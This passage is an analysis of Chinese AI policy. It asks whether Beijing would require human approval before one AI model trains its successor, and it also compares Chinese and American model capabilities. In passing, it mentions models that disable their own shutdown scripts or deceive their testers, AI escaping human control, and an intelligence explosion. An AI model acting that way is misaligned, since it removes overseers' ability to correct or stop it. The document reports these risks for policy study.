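TC260's advice can still become binding quickly. Sheehan and Singer point out that the committee published a draft list of AI standards four months after the first framework, and that some standards on labeling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025, about 13 months after the framework. At the same pace, a standard based on the warning about recursive self-improvement could take effect around October 2027. Jack Clark thinks a model will probably have fully trained its successor by the end of 2028.

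Labeling was an easier case, though, because the government already wanted it as a way to control information, and companies could comply by adding a mark to their output. A standard on successor training would require regulators to define when a person has really taken part in a decision, and might slow the companies that Beijing most wants to succeed.

### What *anquan* means

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. English speakers in AI policy usually use "safety" for preventing harm from accidents or from a system's own behavior, and "security" for protection from attackers, so the official translators have to choose each time. TC260 is a committee on "cybersecurity" that publishes a "safety" framework, and both words translate *anquan*. The first edition's English text uses "AI safety hazards" and "AI security threats" in one sentence.

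*Anquan* also covers political security. In the 2024 framework, TC260 warned that AI-generated content could threaten "ideological security" and that an adversary could wage "cognitive warfare" by using AI to spread propaganda and shape public opinion. A Chinese official who promises to strengthen AI *anquan* may therefore mean preventing a model from escaping control, protecting a power grid from hackers, or stopping a chatbot from discussing the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

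Critics conclude that Chinese "AI safety" is largely censorship under a more attractive name, and China's binding AI rules give them good reason to. Sheehan and Singer found that control of politically sensitive content has been the main reason for those rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns, and did not expect that to change. On this view, a framework that lists nearly 30 risks is little evidence of which ones the party would sacrifice economic growth to prevent.

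The texts on loss of control are the best evidence that the regulator is concerned with more than censorship, which would not require TC260 to describe models that disable their own shutdown scripts or deceive their testers. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, said the attention to extreme risks was one of the most important changes in the second edition. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that the framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival (China Daily, 2025).

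The party's interest in political control may give it a reason to restrict successor training. Sheehan and Singer note that an AI system that escaped human control would also escape the party's control. Censors also need to know roughly how a model will behave. If one model trained the next without supervision, the company could not be sure that the new model had inherited the old one's political restrictions, and might discover any failure only after testing it.

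But that interest does not necessarily lead to a rule on training. A regulator worried about political content can wait until the model is finished, test it and refuse to let the company release it. Waiting is less safe if the model might act on its own inside the laboratory. So far the binding rules mostly rely on testing finished models and blocking their release. Many officials may think this is enough. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable.

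The loss-of-control texts therefore show that Chinese officials mean more than censorship by AI safety, which refutes the strongest version of the criticism. The texts are still consistent with a weaker version, that Beijing has made rules about political content but only given advice about almost everything else.

### Whether the state could stop a training run

The CAC's strongest routine power is over AI services offered to the public. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. A company cannot legally offer a chatbot to the Chinese public without doing both, so in practice the requirements work like a license. The same measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory that let a model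 train its successor in-house would therefore be exempt until it offered either model to the public there.

The license still gives the CAC some leverage over laboratories. Officials could ask how a company had trained its new model and refuse registration if no person had approved the process. Refusal would be a serious penalty for a company that depends on Chinese customers, such as Tencent or ByteDance, but it would matter less to a laboratory that wanted the model mainly to build another one. It would also come after the training had finished.

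Export controls have even less to do with training itself. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover running a restricted model on servers abroad but would let foreigners keep using Chinese models through websites and apps. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The list is not final, but companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains.

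China's export controls don't apply to a company that trains a successor in Beijing and keeps it there, because nothing is exported. They might affect a company that moved a restricted model to a foreign data center, for example to use chips it could not buy in China, and had the model train a successor there. Even then, officials would be deciding whether the technology could leave China, and they could approve the transfer without asking who was supervising the training.

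Beijing has also reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the best Chinese open-weight models. Chinese companies would lose users and influence abroad, a sacrifice that the framework does not require. The restriction would also make it harder for someone in another country to download a leading Chinese model and have it train a successor, but the developer could still use the model however it liked. The motive might also be to keep valuable technology away from the United States, in which case the restriction would be weak evidence of Beijing's willingness to forgo autonomous successor training.

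The state could still act without a new law. In July 2021 the CAC ordered Chinese app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi, days after the company listed in New York, and a year later it fined Didi about 8 billion yuan for mishandling data. If the leadership decided that a training run threatened national security, officials could probably halt it within days, but they would find it much harder to learn about the run in time.

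Thorbecke cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China. Only a few companies have the computing power and staff to train a model near the frontier, so regulators would need to watch only those, but they would need to know what was happening inside the laboratories. The Straits Times notes that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic has advocated. China's standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments.

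Officials also acknowledge gaps in testing. According to 央广网, Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division of the CAC's data and technology center, told state television in September 2026 that China still lacked routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. These problems are more familiar than successor training and easier to test for, because an inspector can examine a finished model or a piece of code. An inspector checking whether a person really took part in training a model would need records of who made each decision and when.

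Enforcement is therefore likely to be strictest where the rules are clear and regulators can see violations from outside, as with a chatbot's political answers. They could not see from outside that a company had quietly stopped having people approve its training runs. Unless an employee reported the change, the CAC might learn of it only when the company applied to release the resulting model.

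## What the Chinese leadership has said about loss of control and about AGI

Chinese regulators take direction from the Communist Party leadership. Since 2023, leaders and senior diplomats have repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control, but none appears to have said publicly that an AI system must have a person's approval to train another. The leadership has also told the country to look for ways to build AGI.

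### International statements from 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse". He said people should be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI includes the speech in its memo of encouraging Chinese statements.

Three months later the Foreign Ministry published the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's main statement of principles for other countries. In it, the ministry asked organizations that develop AI to always keep it under human control, and supported talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. The principle of human control could imply a ban on autonomous successor training or only much weaker rules, because the ministry did not specify which decisions people must keep.

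In November 2023 China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first international AI safety summit, in Britain. The signatories agreed that many of AI's risks cross borders and that countries should address them together. They also acknowledged that unintended problems in controlling AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration put no specific duties on AI developers.

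Talks between the two governments achieved less. When they met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, the Americans brought some of their best technical experts to talk about safety. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that the Chinese delegation consisted more of foreign-policy officials with other priorities, and that the talks stalled.

In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Biden reached one specific agreement, saying publicly that AI should not control nuclear weapons. In form, this is the closest precedent for a human-approval rule, because two rivals named a decision and agreed that people must make it. But the promise was easy to make, because neither government had announced any plan to let AI launch missiles and the leaders set up no inspections. Companies in both countries are already automating AI research and expect to profit from it, so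 a similar promise about successor training would require them to give up more.

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang came closer to discussing an AI race at Davos in January 2025, when he called "reckless competition among countries" over AI a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious and serious danger that people ignore. He offered to discuss "robust rules", with the United Nations at the center. That April, Xi told a Politburo study session that AI could bring unprecedented risks.

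In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework for governing AI "as soon as possible" and proposed a world AI cooperation organization. The Foreign Ministry called for a widely recognized safety framework in its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published at the same time.

The World AI Cooperation Organization now exists and is based in Shanghai. Xinhua, the state news agency, calls it the first intergovernmental organization for AI in its commentary *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026). Its stated purpose is to help developing countries build, use and govern AI so that they can catch up. Xinhua mentions no power to inspect laboratories or limit training. China has therefore put its diplomatic effort mainly into spreading AI, and an agreement on successor training would need a different institution or a much broader mandate for this one.

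### Xi's speech in July 2026

Xi attended the World AI Conference for the first time on July 17, 2026, and gave his most detailed speech on AI so far. He said countries should share AI openly, keep it safe and controllable, respect different cultures, and govern it together.

In the safety passage, Xi said that, with AI advancing so quickly, countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control". The second phrase repeats the 2023 Initiative almost exactly, so outsiders learn little from it. But it matters inside China that the country's top leader has now said it in person, since an official who wanted to propose a human-approval rule could quote him.

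In *Kimi and Xi*, staff of the newsletter ChinaTalk discussed how much the speech would change in practice. Irene Zhang said that Chinese documents on AI had used much the same themes since about 2022, with somewhat more on safety now. She assumed that Xi was setting a general direction, not instructing the CAC, the regulator. Aqib Zakaria thought that Beijing saw AI as similar to the internet, something to spread as widely as possible while maintaining good cybersecurity. On that view, promoting open models does not conflict with promising human control. But cybersecurity mostly protects systems from outsiders, and no outsider is involved when a laboratory lets its own model train a successor.

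ChinaTalk's editor, Jordan Schneider, compared the speech to Xi's at Davos in 2017, where he presented China as a champion of open trade. Within weeks, China was putting economic pressure on South Korea over an American missile defense system. This is a good reason not to treat a conciliatory speech as a forecast. Schneider also thought the government could change course quickly if an AI system frightened it.

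### The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion"

On November 16, 2026, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, the Communist Party's main theory journal, *Qiushi*, published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), or "How to respond to the real-world challenges of global AI governance". Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", Qing wrote, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival.

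This takes up one sentence of a long article. Qing raised it after discussing deepfakes of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and the danger that military AI could misjudge a situation and escalate a conflict, and introduced it as more alarming than those risks. Elsewhere, Qing wrote that advanced agents already show signs of continuous "self-evolution", and that existing tests cannot predict how far their abilities will go. TC260 had made a similar statement about recursive self-improvement two months earlier.

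Qing's phrase is 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*). An "intelligence explosion" is a rapid rise in AI's abilities caused by AI repeatedly improving AI. The usual Chinese translation is 智能爆炸 (*zhineng baozha*), which uses the ordinary word for a bomb going off. *Baofa* means an eruption or outbreak, and writers also use it for any sudden surge, such as one in sales. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), some Chinese readers therefore prefer the looser translation "intelligence burst".

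The stronger meaning fits the context better, because a surge in the number of AI products would not explain why AI acquired goals of its own. But Qing did not define the term or describe one model training the next, so the term could also mean rapid progress in general.

**The author's authority.** *Qiushi* gives no position or institution for Qing Yuan. "Qing Yuan" could be a pen name, which Party publications often use for articles by their own staff or by a group. Xi publishes in the journal under his own name, and an article by him would carry far more weight.

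*China just told its tech giants to stop fighting on price*, a report by the technology news site TNW on a different *Qiushi* commentary, describes the journal's commentaries as reflecting official policy direction. That commentary told internet companies to end their price wars and invest in AI, but Qing's article gives AI laboratories no comparable instruction.

Party journals also print views that are hard to reconcile with Qing's. In June 2026 *Hongqi Wengao*, a sister journal of *Qiushi*, published *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), in which the scholar Yang Jianlei described panic about "machines replacing humans" as a misunderstanding of the technology. Yang argued that AI is a new tool of production with no independent consciousness or values, and that people should stop talking about it as if it were a being. AI could escape control without being conscious, so the two articles do not strictly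 contradict each other. But an official who read only Yang would see little reason to restrict successor training. The Party seems to allow a range of opinion on this question, including Qing's.

Others had raised such fears in the official press before Qing. In January 2026 the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), a dialogue about superintelligence with Zeng Yi, the scientist who signed the Beijing red lines and later criticized them. An expert commentary on the CAC's website had already mentioned threats to human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment nonetheless calls the *Qiushi* passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

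There are good reasons to think policy has not changed. Qing's main sentence on control, which lists laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, comes almost word for word from Xi's July speech. The risk is described in more alarming terms than before, but the proposed measures are the same. Qing also called on countries to draw safety red lines, without naming any, and in the same sentence asked them to leave industry reasonable room to experiment.

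Qing also did not call for AI development to slow down. In the article, Qing treated slow governance as the problem and recommended using AI to find risks sooner, so that innovation and control can advance together. This is compatible with a human-approval rule, but Qing did not propose one.

Other recommendations would make an international rule harder to agree on. Qing wanted each country to choose its own way of governing AI, but a limit on successor training would work only if the leading countries applied roughly the same one. Qing also advised countries to build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Qing listed autonomous weapons, algorithms and data protection as harder subjects for long-term dialogue, but did not list successor training. It is among the most sensitive subjects, because an inspector would need to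 see how a country's best laboratories build their models.

Eleven days later, *Qiushi* published a shorter version on its website, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), which reprints only the article's last part, on remedies. The passage on human survival was in the first part, so its omission shows little about whether the editors had second thoughts.

Because the Party's theory journal published the article, which warns officials that the danger is real, it is harder to argue that Chinese leaders would reject limits because they consider the danger imaginary. The leaders could still decide that the best protection is to have stronger AI than anyone else.

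### AGI in the Five-Year Plan

In March 2026 China adopted its 15th Five-Year Plan, which DigiChina describes as a central guide to Chinese policy through 2030. The plan encourages work on AI agents and robots and tells the country to "explore pathways" toward AGI.

The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean AI with many uses. Qian thinks that was a safe reading in 2017, when the term appeared in earlier government plans, but not in 2026. The new plan separately mentions "general-purpose large models", in a sentence about developing them alongside industry-specific models. If the term for AGI meant the same thing, the plan would have little reason to include both.

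But "explore" is a cautious verb. The passage gives no deadline for AGI, and the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI. Qian describes Beijing as curious about AGI but not committed to it, and notes that the government's plans for 2026 concentrate on putting AI to use. Sheehan makes a similar point in Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, a collection of expert interviews. He says Xi sees AI as something that will help a huge number of industries, and that China's political leaders, unlike Americans in the field, don't tend to ask whether each new result means AGI is close.

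The AGI clause is weak evidence against China adopting a human-approval rule, because a country can pursue AGI and still have people approve every training run, as OpenAI says it will. But the clause may have a larger practical effect than its wording suggests. Qian observes that state-backed laboratories present AGI research as serving official economic goals, and they can now also cite the national plan. If the CAC wanted to stop a self-training project, the laboratory could reply that it was exploring a pathway to AGI.

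Chinese leaders might also see AGI and superintelligence as quite different things. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies increasingly take AGI seriously but not AI far beyond human ability. If leaders think the same way, they would see AGI as a source of economic growth and an intelligence explosion as a distant danger. They could then promote AGI and warn about an intelligence explosion without noticing that autonomous successor training might lead quickly from one to the other.

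### The state security minister on American models

On September 13, 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described AI as a threat to China in an article for a government outlet. Chen, whose ministry handles intelligence and counterintelligence, wrote that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, The Straits Times reports. His examples included Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which are both skilled at hacking.

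In *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, Rao (2026) reports that Chen named six main risks, including one to the security of China's political system. Chen put risks to social stability first, including deepfakes, influence operations and large-scale "cognitive warfare". Cyberattacks came second. Thorbecke (2026) points out in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that Chen did not mention human extinction.

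The *Qiushi* article warns that AI might escape everyone's control, while Chen's warns mainly that people, including foreign adversaries, might use AI against China. Countering foreign adversaries is part of a security minister's job, so his emphasis does not show that the whole leadership dismisses loss of control. But his concern could easily become an argument for autonomous successor training. If American laboratories used it to build even better hacking models, China's security services would want equally strong models for defense, and using the same method might be the quickest way to get them.

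His concern could also support a mutual limit, because his ministry would benefit if American companies had to build the next model like Mythos more slowly and with people involved. Chen called instead for stronger AI security at home, which China can pursue without trusting Washington, and did not propose a mutual limit.

The state could also take over the training itself. ChinaTalk's staff imagined a "black box" scenario in which officials find that a Chinese laboratory has built an exceptionally capable model, keep the full version for the government and let the company release only a weakened one. Three staff members gave this a 15% chance. Such a takeover would increase state control, but it would not necessarily keep people in charge of training. An intelligence agency could let its model build a successor as easily as a company could, and with less publicity.

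### MIRI's reading: China is willing to coordinate

MIRI, a nonprofit, reads the public statements as evidence that China wants to work with other countries, and says in a memo that China has been consistently willing to do so since at least 2017. MIRI favors an international halt to the development of superintelligence, which would require China's cooperation.

Its main evidence is that a president, a premier, a vice premier and an ambassador have all consistently called for international rules, over several years and in different settings. If Beijing wanted to keep every option open, it could have said much less. China also has an obvious interest in helping to write the rules, because otherwise the United States and its allies may write them without it.

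But the memo is a collection of favorable statements, and MIRI left out the Five-Year Plan's passage on AGI and Chen's article, though both had appeared by the time it updated the memo in October. Several quotations are from scientists, who do not speak for the government. The officials mostly asked for a framework, which could mean anything from shared technical standards to inspections. Someone who wanted to show that China was determined to win a race could compile an equally one-sided memo from industrial policy documents.

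MIRI's reading suggests that China would accept a rule requiring human approval for successor training if the United States accepted the same rule and China had an equal part in writing it. It does not imply that China would adopt the rule alone. The Geneva talks count against this reading, because the Americans came ready to discuss technical safety and the Chinese delegation did not. But the talks took place in 2024, before Chinese models had reached the frontier and before the *Qiushi* article.

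### Singer and Sheehan's reading: control follows confidence

Singer and Sheehan start from what the government did at home. They argue that the Party uses technology to drive growth when it feels behind, and tightens control when it feels strong. They divide the period since 2017 into four parts:

| Period | China's view of its own AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy state investment, few rules |
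| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States or ahead in some fields, such as facial recognition | Growth of 8.4% in 2021, after the first lockdowns | Large fines, investigations, and rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after the release of ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules to help companies catch up |
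| From early 2025 | Confident again, after DeepSeek's R1 | Weak; venture funding for AI start-ups fell by almost half in a year | Some tighter control, but no clear direction by July 2025 |

In April 2023, for example, the CAC published draft rules on generative AI that required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and of everything their models produced, which was practically impossible. Chinese scholars objected in public, and companies such as Baidu lobbied in private. ChatGPT had recently shown how far behind China was, and the economy was struggling. The final version, published in July, was considerably milder. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan summed up the mood by titling an article "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," a phrase common in Party circles.

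On this reading, a Chinese rule against autonomous successor training is most likely when leaders believe that their companies have caught up and that the economy can bear the cost. It is least likely when American models seem to be pulling ahead, because officials would then see such training as a way to catch up. American export controls could therefore make Beijing less willing to restrain Chinese laboratories if the controls kept those laboratories well behind.

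A confident government would not necessarily restrict autonomous successor training. In the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, the state targeted monopolies, wealthy founders and content that threatened the Party line, and was not trying to prevent loss of control. In 2025 officials reportedly screened DeepSeek's investors, and some of its employees had to give up their passports. These measures protect secrets, but such close monitoring may also make officials more likely to learn that a laboratory has stopped having people approve its training runs.

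The pattern is based on only a few policy shifts, and other events could explain them. The crackdown coincided with the pandemic and with Xi's campaign against inequality, and the softer period followed protests against lockdowns. Singer and Sheehan acknowledge that their two indicators, technological confidence and economic growth, now point in opposite directions for the first time since 2017, which makes Beijing harder to predict.

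The signs from 2026 are also mixed. Xi gave his speech just after Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ChinaTalk's staff thought had brought China closer to the best American models than Americans had assumed. Two months later, Chen wrote about American models that China needed to defend itself against. Leaders who think their country's models are close behind in general ability, but who feel exposed to attack, have reasons both to tighten control and to continue development.

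The two readings differ most clearly over what China would do if it were behind and the United States offered a mutual limit. MIRI's reading suggests that Beijing would accept, while a simple version of Singer and Sheehan's suggests that it would refuse, because a country that is behind wants to develop faster. But Singer and Sheehan's history is about rules that China imposed on its own companies, and those rules slowed nobody else. A mutual ban on autonomous successor training would also stop the country in the lead from using it to get further ahead, so a government that feared falling permanently behind might have more reason to sign than one that expected to win. Beijing would need a way to check that American laboratories were complying, and neither Xi's speech nor the *Qiushi* article proposes one.

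## How closely Chinese models trail the frontier

Chinese leaders may be more willing to restrain their laboratories if they think these have nearly caught up. Estimates published in 2026 put the best Chinese models two to eight months behind the American frontier, depending on the model, the tests and the date from which the evaluators counted.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the three-month estimate

Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November 2026, was the strongest open-weight model in early December. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated that it was about three months behind the best publicly available models. The estimate uses the Progress Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which places models from different years on one scale. Kimi scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first public closed model to reach that level,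 93 days before Kimi. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

The 93 days include about a month that passed after Kimi's release. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4, and a gap measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out.

Raschka compared only open-weight models with closed ones, and a Chinese company might have a better closed model. Earlier in the year, the best open-weight model was a fair stand-in for the best Chinese one. In May data from the research group Epoch AI, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 on a combined index, and Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, released the same day, scored 151.6. The leading American open-weight model in December, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the frontier.

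### Six to seven months in cybersecurity

Epoch AI's hacking estimate is for a different Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared it with closed models in mid-October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro was released.

The comparison uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges results from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains the calculation. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

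1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a more capable model should score higher. Epoch AI finds the capability values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The cybersecurity version adds 34 hacking benchmarks.

GLM-5.3 scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place that between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April), which implies a lag of six to seven months. Two American models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

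Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, about four months after GPT-5.5 and five months after GPT-5.4. A buyer might measure the cybersecurity gap by the announcement date, which makes it four to five months. That is still wider than Kimi's two-month gap at release, but much of the apparent difference between "three months" and "six to seven" comes from the choice of dates.

### What government evaluators found

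American and British government bodies run their own tests, so developers cannot choose the benchmarks. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. It later judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, to be similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, but CAISI considered it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

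Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same two models on hacking alone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the tests, which consisted of 70 short tasks and a set of longer simulated attacks. One attack is a 32-step break-in to a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

An independent tracker, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives much smaller gaps for both models. For each, it looks up the earliest closed model with the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general ranking of current models.

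| Evaluator and test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, general index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | More than 7 months | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, overall | 8 months | About 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | No figure | About 4 months |

The estimates for DeepSeek's model differ by a factor of almost four, so credible figures can be found to support either the claim that China has caught up or the claim that it is far behind. For successor training, AISI's long attacks are probably a better guide than its short tasks, because training a model also means carrying out a long plan in which early mistakes spoil later steps. However, AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or persistence.

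*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a June assessment from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that policymakers should judge Chinese systems by what they can do rather than by how far they trail American ones. A model that can run a cyberattack is dangerous even if an American model is better. Remler still ranks the leading Chinese systems behind those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of difficult software repairs, the Chinese systems solved about 50% of the problems, compared with more than 55% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

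The argument applies well to successor training. If training a successor requires a certain level of ability, a Chinese laboratory could attempt it once its models reached that level, whatever American laboratories had achieved by then, so a lag would affect only the date. If an American model could do the job at the end of 2028, a lag of three to eight months would put the first capable Chinese model between spring and late summer 2029.

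### How the estimates have moved since 2024

The gap has narrowed since late 2024, but unevenly. By yaroslavvb's measure, it peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek's V3 reached the level of Claude 3 Opus. A month later, DeepSeek released R1, one of the first strong reasoning models outside the United States. At release, by Raschka's method, R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 (July 2026) was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.

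Averages over longer periods show less of a trend. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since the start of 2023, and its figure for the first five months of 2026 was four months. The gap between Chinese and American models was larger, because the best open models were not always Chinese. Epoch AI calculated that it had averaged seven months since 2023 and had ranged from four to 14 months.

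Kimi K3 changed many people's estimates of how far Chinese models trail the frontier. Before its release, Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, described the debate as being between six and nine months. Afterwards, it thought three to five months more likely. It also said that DeepSeek's R1 came from adopting one new idea unusually quickly, while Moonshot's K3 reflected good work across data, algorithms, architecture and tools, which is easier to repeat.

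The sources disagree about whether the American lead in hacking is growing or shrinking. Remler's charts, which use the CyBench benchmark, show it widening up to the spring of 2026. In AISI's tests it shrank, with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026. But both Chinese models that AISI tested matched American models from before April 2026. That month, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, and AISI did not assume that open models would soon repeat them.

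Extending a trend line is risky in either direction. In mid-2026 the software company Doubleword fitted a line to the shrinking gap on the Artificial Analysis index. Its *Prediction* (2026) forecast, partly as a joke, that the gap would reach zero around December 3, 2026. Raschka published the 93-day estimate on December 3.

### What a lag means in capability

If Chinese models follow the same path as American ones, only later, a three-month lag equals about 3.5 ECI points, because the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That is close to the 3.7-point gap in Epoch AI's May data between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released four months apart.

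The gap looks larger when measured by the length of task a model can complete. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. In November 2026 it reported that the length of task models can complete half the time was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, a follower three months behind would trail by a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, and one six and a half months behind would trail by a factor of about 3.5. If the leader could handle a 24-hour task, the follower could handle one of 13 or 14 hours with a three-month lag, or about seven hours with a lag of six and a half months.

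Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted METR's data and found open models 4.4 months behind closed ones, which could complete tasks 1.74 times as long. That ratio assumes that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At the faster pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the same lag would mean a ratio of 2.3, so a follower can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability grows.

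Measured ECI gaps are also larger than the simple conversion predicts. A four-month lag converts to 4.7 points, but Epoch AI found an average gap of eight points in early 2026. This is probably because Epoch AI used a lenient test for catching up, which counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of repeated calculations on resampled data. Requiring a strictly higher score lengthens the lag to six months, which converts to seven points.

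### What the estimates leave out

Outside estimates of the gap leave out models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April 2026 and released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public in June. An estimate that starts from Fable 5's release therefore misses about two months of Anthropic's lead. Chinese laboratories also have unreleased models, but they have usually had more reason to release them quickly to win users. Leaving out unreleased models matters a great deal for successor training, because a laboratory would probably use its best internal model for that work.

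Developers also choose which results to publish. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported for it, and beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.3 beat the leading American models at finding known security flaws but trailed them at turning flaws into working attacks (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). A company that published only one of those two results could make its model look either ahead of the American models or behind them.

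Public benchmarks are also a weak measure because developers can tune their models to them. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, compared 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. Epoch AI says its own estimate may be too low for the same reason.

### Skill at AI research

The gap in AI research ability may be larger or smaller than the gap in general scores. The most direct comparison comes from PostTrainBench, which gives an AI agent a partly trained model and limited computing time, then scores the agent on how much it improves the model. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that GLM-5.2 led all models on this test. SemiAnalysis, citing Z.ai, describes it only as the highest-ranked open-source model. Even the weaker claim suggests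 that a Chinese model is competitive at one small part of AI research.

Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work, however, suggests that the best Chinese models are further behind in research than in general scores. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, including research design and data analysis, with one attempt each and no human help. Mantell and Stewart report that closed models did best on well-defined tasks and fell short at designing informative experiments, while open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks. Eleven tasks are too few to estimate the lag in months, but they resemble a researcher's ordinary work more than a benchmark does.

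### Computing power under export controls

American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips and to the machines that make them. Remler cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States would have more than ten times China's computing capacity if it exported no advanced chips. Z.ai's Tang Jie said in early 2026 that the gap between Chinese and American AI might be widening, and the company said it was pushing every chip to its limit just to serve customers.

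Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. An American official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Domestic supply had probably grown by September 2026, when Z.ai alone was running one model on more than 100,000 Chinese chips, though some of those may not have been Huawei's. Using Chinese chips to serve customers frees scarcer foreign ones for training.

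Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Z.ai's entire research and development budget for the first half of that year was about $300 million.

Chinese companies have followed the frontier closely despite the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 calculations and, much more speculatively, that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. Kimi came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150, with about an eleventh of the computing power by these estimates. Followers need less computing power partly because the leader has already run the experiments that failed.

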